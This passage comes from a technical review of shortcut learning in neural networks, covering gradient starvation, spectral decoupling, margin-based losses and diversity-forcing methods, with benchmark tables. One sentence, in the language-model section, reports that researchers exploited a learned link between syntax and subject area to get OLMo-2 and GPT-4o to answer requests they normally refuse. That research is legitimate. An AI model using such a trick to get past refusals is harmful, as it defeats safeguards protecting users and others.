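Grocery comes close to passing the three checks. Researchers can corrupt the text without touching the pictures, and a simple network trained on the pictures alone scored about 67. Giving the pictures their own learning signal more than tripled the score with corrupted text. This differs slightly from removing the text from training, but it tests the mechanism more directly because it restores the signal that starvation is supposed to remove. The gain on Movies was small, so a lack of signal probably isn't the main problem there. Corrupted text also adds noise to the final prediction, so the test may understate what the network learned about the pictures.

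With both inputs intact, the separate losses changed the score by less than a point on every dataset. The starvation occurred but did little harm as long as the stronger input kept working.

### A detector that stopped finding large drones

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) proposes starvation as the reason a drone detector lost an ability. The detector trained on three sets of thermal video in turn, and the third contains mostly tiny drones and no large ones. The table shows its detection scores on the first set, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after training on the third.

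| Drone size | Share of the third set | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 87.9% | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Small | 11.9% | 0.559 | 0.060 |
| Normal | 0.3% | 0.684 | 0.079 |
| Large | 0% | 0.494 | 0.000 |

The weights moved less in this stage than in the previous one, but the damage was far greater. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suspected that the detector's knowledge of large drones had decayed for lack of gradient, rather than simply being overwritten by new learning.

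To check, they ran 60 batches from the first and third sets through the detector as it was before the third stage, without updating it. They recorded the gradient reaching each of its three output heads, which handle targets of different sizes. The head for the smallest targets received a gradient of 0.510 from the third set and almost none from the first, which contains hardly any tiny drones. This supports the idea that a head learns only when the data contain targets of the size it handles.

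Large drones produced almost no box-position error even on the first set (0.001, against 0.020 for drones of all sizes). The detector's reference boxes are much smaller than a large drone, so its ability to find large drones was fragile from the start. The third set produced an error of 0.096, so strong gradients from tiny drones were also changing layers that all sizes share. Nguyen and colleagues therefore preferred the description "scale-conditioned gradient imbalance" to starvation of one head.

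This isn't gradient starvation in the sense of one feature fitting the examples that another could have learned from, because the third set had no large drones to learn from. Small drones also undermine the explanation, since they made up nearly 12% of the third set, yet the detector lost almost 90% of its score on them. Mixing in 300 images from the first set, balanced by size, cut the overall loss from 0.605 to 0.221, but that would reduce most kinds of forgetting. The stages also differed in learning rate, batch size and protection against forgetting, and the third stage had only one run per method.

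### Language models

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models tie sentence structure to subject area. They defined structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun. Their training set has 21,606 examples that link pairs of names, such as Paris and France, and each type of relation has its own sentence structure. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on it and asked the models for the same facts using a structure from another subject area.

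| Model size (parameters) | Usual structure | Usual structure, words replaced by antonyms | Another area's structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Changing the structure roughly halved accuracy, while replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference. Larger models were no less affected. Shaib and colleagues found similar signs in models they had not fine-tuned. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 when synonyms replaced the usual wording and 0.48 when the structure came from another area. They also used the association to get OLMo-2 and GPT-4o to answer requests the models normally refuse.

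These experiments show that the models used sentence structure, but not that structure kept them from learning meaning. To avoid giving away the subject, Shaib and colleagues wrote neutral sentences that say little more than "X is related to Y". The structure may then be the only sign of whether the answer should be Paris's country or its continent. If the wording contained no harder feature to learn, relying on structure could be the best available strategy. A better test of whether structure blocks learning would fine-tune the same models on sentences that state the relation, with the structures shuffled across subject areas in one run and fixed in the other.

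*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts in text classifiers automatically. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and writes a small program to detect each one. The method uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label. A language model then edits texts to remove each selected pattern while preserving the meaning, and the method measures how far the classifier's prediction moves.

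On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns examined and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. RoBERTa ignored patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. On a sentiment task, the method found no pattern that the model relied on, and correcting for the candidate patterns anyway did not help. A model therefore does not necessarily use a cue that predicts the label in its data, and two models trained on the same data can rely on different cues.

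Ravuru and Srivastava then refitted the final layer on data balanced across the confirmed patterns. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set in which sentences share many words but often differ in meaning. The gain suggests that the classifiers already represented some of the harder information but gave it too little weight. Alavi trained on examples rewritten in 12 ways to break surface cues, which comes closer to a test for blocked learning. Accuracy on HANS rose only from 59.0% to 64.7%. The rewrites may have missed the cues that matter most on HANS, so this is weak evidence either way.

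### When ignoring the weaker feature helps

If the easy cue keeps working, a network that neglects harder features may lose nothing, and forcing it to use them can make it worse. The results in *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* show a mild case on Reddit-M, where the pictures are much more informative than the text. Increasing the weight on the text's separate loss gradually lowered the score with both inputs intact. With the weight tuned, the two methods were nearly tied, so learning the weaker feature did little harm.

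Removing a reliable cue can reduce accuracy far more. Alavi's cat and dog network was 99.2% accurate when the artificial cues kept their usual relation to the label, whereas the animals alone allow about 73%. On UrbanCars, methods that used labels for both cues lowered ordinary accuracy from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%. The lowest figure comes from a method that discards images until all groups are the same size, so having less data probably caused part of that loss.

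*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found the same trade-off for shortcuts based on image frequencies (fine or coarse visual patterns). Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, models generally did better on those with such shortcuts, but they did worse on the same classes when tested on artistic renditions, which don't preserve the original texture.

### Blocked learning against poor weighting

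Alavi's two experiments on photographs allow a rough estimate of how much of the failure comes from features the network never learned. The second used a network pretrained on ImageNet and images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with a watermark as an extra cue. The table compares worst-group accuracy after standard training, after refitting only the final layer on images with altered cues, and after training the whole network on such images.

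| Experiment | Standard training | Final layer refitted | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, random starting weights | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |
| Birds, ImageNet starting weights | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |

The final layer accounts for about 92% of the recoverable loss in the pretrained network, which leaves 2.5 points that could come from blocked learning. It accounts for only about 27% in the network that started from random weights.

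Most classifiers in use are pretrained, so the bird experiment is probably closer to the usual case. Blocked learning would then lower worst-group accuracy by a few points, while poor weighting of features the network already has would lower it by tens of points. Blocked learning likely accounts for a larger share of the loss on tasks that pretraining doesn't prepare a network for, in encoders of weaker inputs, and in pretraining itself, as the texture preference of ImageNet networks suggests. These figures come from two experiments with artificial cues, and nobody seems to have separated the two causes in a large language model.

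## Can a different loss function prevent it?

A different loss function can make a network rely less on a simple cue, but mostly when the cue sometimes fails, and the gains depend on careful tuning. The two main proposals are based on competing explanations. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the problem to gradient starvation and add a penalty on large logits, which they call spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues attribute it to standard training favoring large output margins. They propose losses that stop rewarding extra confidence, and they count spectral decoupling as one of these. Independent tests of spectral decoupling have found gains on some datasets and none on others.

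### Penalising the logits

Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared logits over the training examples. A network that already classifies an example correctly by its colour can lower the cross-entropy further by relying more on colour or by learning another feature, such as shape. Relying more on colour also raises the logits of all the other examples that colour already fits, which increases the penalty. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that learning a new feature therefore lowers the cross-entropy with a smaller increase in the penalty.

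Their formal argument uses the linearised network, where weight decay couples the equation for each example's remaining signal α_i to every other example k through K_ik = Σ_j u_ij s_j² u_kj. The new penalty removes this coupling in three steps:

- The sum of the squared logits equals Σ_j s_j² θ_j², where θ_j is the network's weight along feature j. Weight on a strong feature now costs more than the same weight on a weak one, whereas weight decay charges the same for both.
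- For the same α values, the best weight along feature j is smaller than under weight decay by a factor of s_j².
- This factor cancels the s_j² in K_ik and leaves Σ_j u_ij u_kj. If there are at least as many features as examples, that sum is 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise.

The equation for example i then contains no other example:

dα_i/dt = η [ log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/λ ].

This equation is the same for every example, so all examples converge to the same output margin m, which solves m(1 + e^m) = 1/λ. The margin is about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 3.4 for λ = 0.01.

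With spectral decoupling, the network's response to feature j becomes m Σ_i u_ij, which doesn't depend on the strength of any feature. In the simulated case with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8, strengthening feature 1 raised the ratio between the two responses from about 7:1 to about 23:1 under weight decay, but left it at about 7:1 under spectral decoupling. Spectral decoupling therefore removes gradient starvation in the formal sense, but the network still uses the features unequally.

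The penalty can achieve little in the linear model with inputs (4y, y). The cross-entropy and the penalty both depend on the weights only through the margin 4w₁ + w₂, so gradient descent still raises the weights in the ratio 4 to 1. With λ = 0.1 the margin stops growing at 1.63, and the smaller feature contributes only 0.10 to it. If the larger feature changes sign, the logit for the true label is −1.44, so the model is still wrong, though less confident than without the penalty.

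### Results for spectral decoupling

On the two interlocking crescents, standard training learns an almost straight boundary close to the points, while spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary with a larger margin in input space. Pezeshki and colleagues then tested spectral decoupling on image datasets.

| Data and measure | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | Basis for choosing the settings |
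|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 23.7% | 68.4% | Accuracy in the test environment |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 40.4% | 83.2% | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 94.6% | 91.6% | Worst-group accuracy |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | 30.1% | 67.7% | Average of ordinary and attacked accuracy |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack | 14.3% | 24.9% | Average of ordinary and attacked accuracy |

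The flipped labels in Colored MNIST limit a network that uses only shape to 75% accuracy, and a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. Spectral decoupling came within five points of that and slightly beat invariant risk minimisation (67.1%). Invariant risk minimisation requires knowing which of the two training sets each image comes from, while spectral decoupling used the two sets pooled.

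The spectrally decoupled network still learned colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues blanked out the digits and left only the reversed colours, both it and the standard network scored 9.4%, so both were following colour. The standard network was completely certain of its predictions (entropy 0.00), while the spectrally decoupled one was less certain (0.41). With the digits restored, their shape could outweigh the decoupled network's weaker colour signal.

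Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings for every method using the test environment, as is common for this dataset, but they warn that one can't generally assume access to it. Tuning this way matters a great deal here because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. In an idealised linear model given one clean number for colour and one for shape, even a very strong penalty leaves colour with about twice the weight of shape, so colour still decides whenever the two disagree. The penalty alone doesn't explain the result. They switched it on only after 450 of the 2,000 training steps, and this timing, also tuned on the test environment, may account for much of the gain. They note that ordinary overfitting also began at step 450, so it might be possible to choose the timing without looking at the test set.

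The CelebA result uses a variant that pulls the logits towards a target γ instead of zero, with a separate λ and γ for each class. Choosing these four settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels. The dataset has 5.65 times as many dark-haired people as blond ones, and the worst group under standard training is blond men, so some of the gain may come from the per-class settings correcting the class imbalance.

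On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack changes each image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. At the chosen value of λ, the penalty did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images (on CIFAR-100 it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%), though larger values did. We would expect a network that uses more features to have a larger margin in the input, but a larger margin is only indirect evidence that the network uses more features.

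### How the cue buys margin cheaply

Puli and colleagues start with tasks where the core feature always determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds. For these tasks, the best possible predictor of the training labels ignores the cue. A network that relies on the cue therefore does worse than it could on the training distribution, which isn't true of Colored MNIST.

In the paper's linear model, the cue is ten times as large as the core feature, so a max-margin classifier can reach the required output margin of 1 with much smaller weights by using the cue. For example, an invented dataset might have 1,000 examples and 10,000 noise inputs, with the cue wrong for 10 of the examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its squared weights sum to 1. A classifier that uses the cue needs a weight of only about 0.12 on it, which gives the majority a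 margin of about 1.2 and the 10 exceptions a margin of about −1.2. It can correct the exceptions by adding a small multiple of their noise patterns to its weights, which raises each exception's margin by about 2.4 and changes the other margins by at most about 0.2. Its squared weights then sum to roughly 0.02, about a fiftieth of the sum for the core-feature classifier.

The proof covers only extreme cases. With the constants that Puli and colleagues use, the bounds for 1,000 examples and 100 exceptions are uninformative unless there are more than a million inputs, while their experiment had 300. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes. They also saw the effect in a network with 200 hidden units trained on 3,000 examples. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 passes.

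Ordinary weight decay didn't solve the problem. In a version with 800 inputs, a very small amount raised test accuracy to about 50%, and larger amounts made it worse. Puli and colleagues suggest that when weights are kept small, a model benefits more from putting weight on a cue that is ten times as large.

### Losses with a preferred margin

Max-margin classifiers can have very different margins on different examples, as long as the smallest is at least 1. Puli and colleagues propose favouring equal margins. In their linear model, they prove that a classifier with fewer weights than training examples must put all its weight on the core feature if its margin is exactly the same on every example.

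The cue raises the margin of the majority and lowers that of the exceptions, so any weight on it creates a margin gap between the two groups. A classifier that uses only the core feature doesn't have this gap. If the cue has any weight, the noise inputs would have to close the gap exactly on every example, and 298 noise weights can't do that for 1,000 examples.

The result has two limits. First, if the cue never fails, a classifier that uses only the cue also gives every example the same margin. Second, when there are more weights than training examples, many classifiers can have equal margins, including some that use the cue. All the large networks in the paper's benchmarks have more weights than examples, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

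Each of their four losses falls as the margin grows, up to a preferred value, and then rises:

- Spectral decoupling adds a multiple of the squared logit to the cross-entropy.
- The log penalty adds a multiple of log(1 + f(x)²), which grows more slowly for large logits.
- The damped loss applies cross-entropy to the margin after shrinking it, by a factor that gets smaller as the margin grows. It is lowest at a margin of 1.278T, where T is a setting. (The main text of the paper gives 0.278T, but that is the margin after shrinking.)
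- The mirrored loss is ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin u. Beyond that, a margin of u + 1 costs as much as one of u − 1.

With these losses, the linear model and the network with 200 hidden units both reached 100% test accuracy, or close to it, within 5,000 passes.

### Results on standard benchmarks

Puli and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained image network on CelebA and Waterbirds, and the language model BERT on CivilComments. They used the four losses with separate settings for each class. Without these settings, the class imbalance could lead a network to fit the common class first and overfit the rest.

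The table shows worst-group accuracy. For the "groups" columns, all settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For the "classes" columns, they were chosen by average accuracy across the classes, which requires no knowledge of the cue. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train an ordinary network and use its behaviour to guess which examples are exceptions.

| Method | CelebA, groups | Waterbirds, groups | CivilComments, groups | CelebA, classes | Waterbirds, classes | CivilComments, classes |
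|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 82.8% | 78.2% | 68.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| Damped loss | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Mirrored loss | 81.1% | 75.9% | 67.8% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
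| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 68.0% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |

All four losses beat standard training in every column, by 5 to 19 points. When group labels were unavailable, which is the more realistic situation, they lost less accuracy than the two-stage methods. An epoch on CelebA took about 20 minutes, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast. Each accuracy figure averages only two runs, so most differences among the four losses are too small to rank them, and spectral decoupling was not clearly better or worse than the others.

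The standard-training row is a reason to discount the earlier CelebA result. *Gradient Starvation* reports 40.4% for standard training on the same task. Puli and colleagues got 72.8% by tuning the learning rate and weight decay, although the two runs differed a lot (a standard deviation of 9.4 points). Against this tuned baseline, the advantage of spectral decoupling shrinks from 43 points to about 9. This suggests that part of its original gain was available without a new loss.

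They have an explanation for this as well. In their best standard run on CelebA, the training loss was about 0.4 in the majority and in the exceptions, which corresponds to margins below 1. They think that a high learning rate and strong weight decay make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing, which imitates their losses by accident. This would also explain why standard training is so sensitive. Of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay they tried on CelebA, only two took standard training above 60%, while every one of the new losses passed 70% with all eight. (They retuned each loss's own settings for each combination, so the comparison flatters the new losses a little.)

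None of the losses removed the problem. On CelebA, the new losses had worst-group accuracy 6 to 10 points below the 89% that Puli and colleagues reached by cutting the dataset down to equal groups. Mislabelled hair colours apparently kept that figure from being higher. On Waterbirds, spectral decoupling was 12 points below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with a similar pretrained network by refitting its final layer on balanced data.

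### Independent tests

Most of the independent tests of spectral decoupling date from 2021. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) tests it on collages of four small images, one each from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In training, all four images always predict the label, but at test time only one at a time still does. The paper also uses two image datasets, BAR and PACS. BAR shows people doing six activities, in different places at training and test time. PACS contains photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, with the paintings held out for testing.

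Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods, using the same architecture and tuning procedure for all of them on each dataset. Their Biased MNIST dataset places a digit in a grid with seven cues, such as background colour and texture. Each digit has a usual value for each cue, which appears in 70% of its training images. In the test images, the cues are unrelated to the digit. They also used GQA-OOD, which consists of questions about pictures, some with rare answers.

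| Test | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Collages, SVHN block only | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| Collages, Fashion-MNIST block only | 51.2% | 50.7% |
| Collages, CIFAR-10 block only | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| BAR, average of 64 models | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| PACS, average of 64 models | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| CelebA, mean over groups | 80.3% | 88.6% |
| Biased MNIST, mean over groups | 42.0% | 41.3% |
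| GQA-OOD, mean of common and rare answers | 44.8% | 46.9% |

Spectral decoupling fails most clearly on the collages. A network can learn to classify each block well above chance when it is the only predictive one (89.7% for SVHN and 68.7% for CIFAR-10). When all four blocks were predictive, networks trained with spectral decoupling relied on the MNIST digit alone. These results are for the best of 32 models on each block, so none of the 32 learned anything useful about the other three blocks.

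The remedy wasn't enough on Biased MNIST, even though it works better when a cue often fails and every cue there fails on 30% of the images. A shortage of exceptions therefore can't be the problem. A method that trains a second network to correct the first reached 56.6%, so improvement was possible. Seven cues at once may be harder to suppress than one, since most images have several that point to the right digit.

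The gain on CelebA confirms the original finding, but the reason for it is less clear. Shrestha and colleagues found that the methods they compared improved accuracy on blond people but reduced it on everyone else. They interpreted this as a shift in predictions towards the minority, without better learning of the task. They also ran each method only once on CelebA and GQA-OOD, so the two-point gain on GQA-OOD could be noise.

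In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues added a cue to a set of 200,000 images of prostate tissue by cutting 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous image had the squares cut out and no benign image did. The simple penalty didn't improve on standard training with weight decay. The variant with four settings raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, close to the 87.5% of a network trained with squares cut out of every image, but they tuned those settings directly on the test set, and small changes to them lost much of the gain.

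The same study's results were more encouraging for ordinary changes in data. On images from outside the training data, such as prostate samples from another hospital, networks trained with spectral decoupling did up to 9.5 percentage points better at detecting prostate cancer or COVID-19. These tests had no planted cue, and Pohjonen and colleagues limited the tuning for them to a simple search on validation data. But hospitals differ in many ways at once, such as scanner sharpness and tissue staining, so these gains don't show that the networks learned features that a simple cue had blocked.

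### Telling starvation and margin preference apart

The two accounts are consistent about what spectral decoupling does in a linearised network with at least as many weights as examples. The decoupled equations lead every example to the same margin, which is what Puli and colleagues want from a loss. The accounts differ on why standard training fails.

When a cue sometimes fails, starvation predicts only a delay in learning the core feature. In a linear experiment by Puli and colleagues, the core feature had still not caught up after 50,000 passes, which favours margin preference. They add that the theory of starvation doesn't apply to their example, because the theorem in *Gradient Starvation* assumes that different examples have almost nothing in common, while many pairs in their data share a large cue. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but the derivation of spectral decoupling doesn't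 use that assumption. Their conclusion still holds, because the derivation needs at least as many features as examples, and a model with 300 weights can't have that many for 1,000 examples. Spectral decoupling nevertheless solved the task, which the equal-margin argument guarantees even though the method's own derivation doesn't.

The starvation account suggests that penalising confidence should push a network towards new features even when a cue never fails. The margin account gives no reason to expect this, because the cue alone can give every example the same margin. The collages fit the margin account. The crescents fit both accounts. Spectral decoupling bent the boundary between them, even though a straight cut along one coordinate separates them perfectly. The margin account can explain this because a straight cut gives nearby points a small margin and distant points a large one, and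 evening out those margins requires a curve.

The margin account is also incomplete. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* examines what happens when the logit penalty becomes very strong. The penalty keeps the logits close to zero, where cross-entropy is almost linear. A linear loss plus a squared penalty is equivalent to squared-error loss, so the decision boundary of a linear network converges to the one that squared error produces. That boundary can still favour the cue, even though the loss no longer rewards large margins.

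The size of this effect depends on how spread out the data are. Suppose the examples form four clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Two large clusters each hold 47.5% of the data, and two small ones, which contain the exceptions, each hold 2.5%. The weight on a cluster's direction is π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ is the spread within clusters. With σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.98 for a large cluster and 0.71 for a small one. With σ = 1, they are 0.32 and 0.02. In simulations with a small nonlinear network and four clusters, a penalty of λ = 1 gave the same boundary as squared error, as the theory predicts.

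This doesn't contradict Puli and colleagues, whose core feature gives the label exactly and doesn't vary within a class. When the core feature does vary within a class, the best linear fit may rely on the cue, and controlling the margins won't change that. Real photographs are probably closer to this case, which may partly explain why the new losses fall short of the best results on Waterbirds.

None of these experiments cleanly separates starvation from margin preference. Spectral decoupling caps the margins and also leaves each example with some signal (about 0.16 at λ = 0.1, compared with 0.5 at the start), so either explanation could account for an improvement. Direct measurements of the signal would help. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses starvation to explain why networks learn from a few coarse image patterns when fine ones are more predictive,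 but notes that Pezeshki and colleagues never explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

A loss whose slope shrinks as a power of the margin, instead of exponentially, would be a better test. Gradients from well-fitted examples would still shrink, so slowly learned features could still starve, but Puli and colleagues note that such losses do not lead to the max-margin classifier. If networks trained this way relied on the cue as much as before, margin preference could not be the main cause. Puli and colleagues mention these losses only as future work.

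## Can training be made to find the features it would otherwise skip?

Training can find many skipped features on artificial data, but the gains on real photographs are mostly smaller. Researchers have tried training several models that must differ from one another, erasing whatever a network learns first, and repeating the examples that an earlier model got wrong. All of these methods need outside information because they can't work out from ordinary training data which feature people want the network to use. The best published results usually come from settings tuned on data that reveal the intended feature.

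### Several models with different input gradients

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to rely on the same simple cue. Shah and colleagues suspect that when ordinary ensembles do help, they combine several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, without finding complex ones such as shape. To get a model that uses shape, training therefore has to make the models differ from one another.

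*Evading the Simplicity Bias* trains up to 96 small classifiers side by side on the same data and penalises them for having similar input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each input number changed slightly. If a model's logit is five times the colour, its gradient with respect to colour and shape is (5, 0), and if the logit is five times the shape, the gradient is (0, 5). The dot product of the gradients is 25 for two colour models and 0 for a colour model and a shape model. The method adds this dot product to the loss for every pair of classifiers at every training example. The classifiers all fit the training labels, but their predictions diverge on inputs unlike the training examples.

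The main test uses the collages of four small images on which spectral decoupling failed. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection when only one block still predicts the label.

| Informative block | 32 ordinary models | 32 models that must differ | 96 models that must differ | Trained on that block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | 50.0% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
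| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2% | 69.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.1% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Each model typically did well on only one block, so the collection covered the features that a single network would have skipped.

Gains on photographs were much smaller. On BAR, the dataset of people doing six activities, the accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, and spectral decoupling reached 67.0%. These figures are for the model that did best on the test set, and picking that model requires test labels. One check suggests that the best models' scores were not just luck. When the researchers picked the best model on the paintings in PACS and used it to detect horses and people in a different dataset, it scored 79.7 out of 100, where 50 is chance, compared with 74.6 for the best ordinary model.

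### A second model that has to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, define difference by the models' predictions. They train one model in the standard way, then train a second model on the same labelled data with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled images. For each unlabelled image the penalty is

−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ),

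where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to class +1. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose a training set contains red crosses labelled +1 and green rings labelled −1, and a first model has learned to predict the label from colour with 99% confidence. The unlabelled images are red rings and green crosses. The table lists five rules a second model could adopt. All five label the training images correctly with 99% confidence, so their training losses are identical.

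| Second model's rule | Red ring | Green cross | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | +1 | −1 | 3.92 |
| +1 if red or a cross | +1 | +1 | 1.97 |
| +1 only if red and a cross | −1 | −1 | 1.97 |
| Colour and shape equally | undecided | undecided | 0.69 |
| Shape | −1 | +1 | 0.02 |

The first model labels the red ring +1 and the green cross −1. To disagree on both, the second model must label the ring −1 and the cross +1. Combined with the training labels, these predictions give the shape rule. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two features that each take two values, when the unlabelled examples are spread evenly over the combinations missing from training.

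The result depends on which unlabelled images are used. If they were more red crosses and green rings, every rule in the table would get the same penalty of 3.92, and nothing would favour shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method also fails when telling the labelled and unlabelled images apart is easier than learning a new feature. For example, if the unlabelled images were all grainy, the second model could follow colour on clean images and reverse it on grainy ones, which would bring the penalty down to 0.02 without using shape.

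The experiments covered the ideal case, where the unlabelled images come from the test conditions, and a harder one, where they come from somewhere else. In the Dominoes images below, the digit always matches the label in training but is unrelated to it at test time. The tumour task uses tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

| Task | Standard training | Unlabelled images from the test conditions | Unlabelled images from elsewhere |
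|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Dominoes, photos | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On the photo dominoes, most of the gain disappeared with pictures from elsewhere, which showed frogs, cats and other things that were neither cars nor trucks. Even the 73.3% is far below what networks achieve when trained on the car and truck photos alone. On Waterbirds, average test accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.7%, and on a dataset of household objects in several visual styles it barely changed.

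### Independent predictions and a few labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a single network with two or more output layers (heads). Every head must fit the training labels, and a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled images towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no clue to another's. They chose independence over disagreement because a head could disagree with another on every image by reversing its answers, while still using the same feature. This prevents the trick with the grainy images.

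Training two heads to be independent requires a different mix of unlabelled images from training them to disagree. A colour head and a shape head are independent across equal numbers of red crosses, red rings, green crosses and green rings. If the set contained only red rings and green crosses, the images on which disagreement training works best, the two heads would always give opposite answers, and the independence penalty would be as large as for two identical heads.

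A person then has to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues ask for labels on 16 of the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right. On MNIST-CIFAR one label was enough. A person could also choose without labels by looking at heat maps that show which part of the image each head responds to and picking the head that responds to the photo.

On MNIST-CIFAR with a digit that always matches the label, the chosen head reached over 75% accuracy, while standard training, group DRO and a method that repeats misclassified examples all stayed at 50%. Lee and colleagues also removed every minority example from Waterbirds, so that the background always matched the bird. Their method reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using the same labels to pick the better of two ordinary networks gave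 only 36.0%, so the labels helped only when the candidates differed. Their own implementation of the input-gradient method reached 33.4%, but it used two models, whereas *Evading the Simplicity Bias* trained at least eight.

The method reached only 55.0% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, probably because gender alone can't fit the CelebA training labels. Lee and colleagues point out that the method's heads will not differ usefully when only one kind of function fits the data.

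### Erasing what a network learns first

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, work inside a single network. They assume that simple features appear in its early layers and then crowd out complex ones further up. The sieve alternates between two steps:

- A small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the main network's features at some intermediate layer. Its gradients don't flow back, so it can use only what is already there.
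- At regular intervals, the auxiliary network stays fixed while the layers below it change so that its prediction becomes equal probabilities for all classes. This erases whatever it had been using.

The main network trains on the labels throughout. Attaching the auxiliary network to a higher layer or making it deeper lets the sieve remove more complex features.

A network trained with the sieve on red zeros and green ones was 99.5% accurate when the colours were random, compared with 57.0% for standard training. The sieve helped much less on MNIST-CIFAR. Accuracy with random digits was 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for standard training, and accuracy with random photos fell to 48.9%. The network had stopped using the digit but had not learned much about cars and trucks.

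The sieve's results on real photographs are stronger, although they all come from networks pretrained on ImageNet. On images that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.0%. On BAR, it reached 72.1%, against 51.9% for standard training. The 51.9% baseline looks weak, since a plain classifier on the frozen features of a larger network averaged 62.0% in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*.

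Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, penalise reliance on the easy feature without erasing it. They first train a model too simple to learn the complex feature, such as a linear classifier for coloured digits. They then train the full network with a penalty on how much information its predictions share with the simple model's. Both models should predict the label, so the penalty counts only what their predictions share once the label is known. They prove that, in a linear model, allowing less of this shared information drives the weight on a spurious feature towards zero.

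If the small model were always right, its predicted classes would add no information beyond the label, and the penalty would be zero. Vasudeva and colleagues instead compute the penalty from predicted probabilities, which vary within a class, so it can still have an effect. On data with one linear coordinate and one slab coordinate, each perfectly predictive of the label, the network used both.

The method assumes that spurious features are the simple ones. In a test of this assumption, a small image network classified the Waterbirds backgrounds with 78.4% accuracy and the birds with 60.4%. On CelebA it was 88.3% accurate for gender and 84.3% for hair colour, so neither is much simpler than the other. The method's worst-group accuracy followed this pattern. It was 84.3% on Waterbirds, close to the best competing method that does not use group labels in training, and 75.3% on CelebA, where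 that competitor reached 81.1%.

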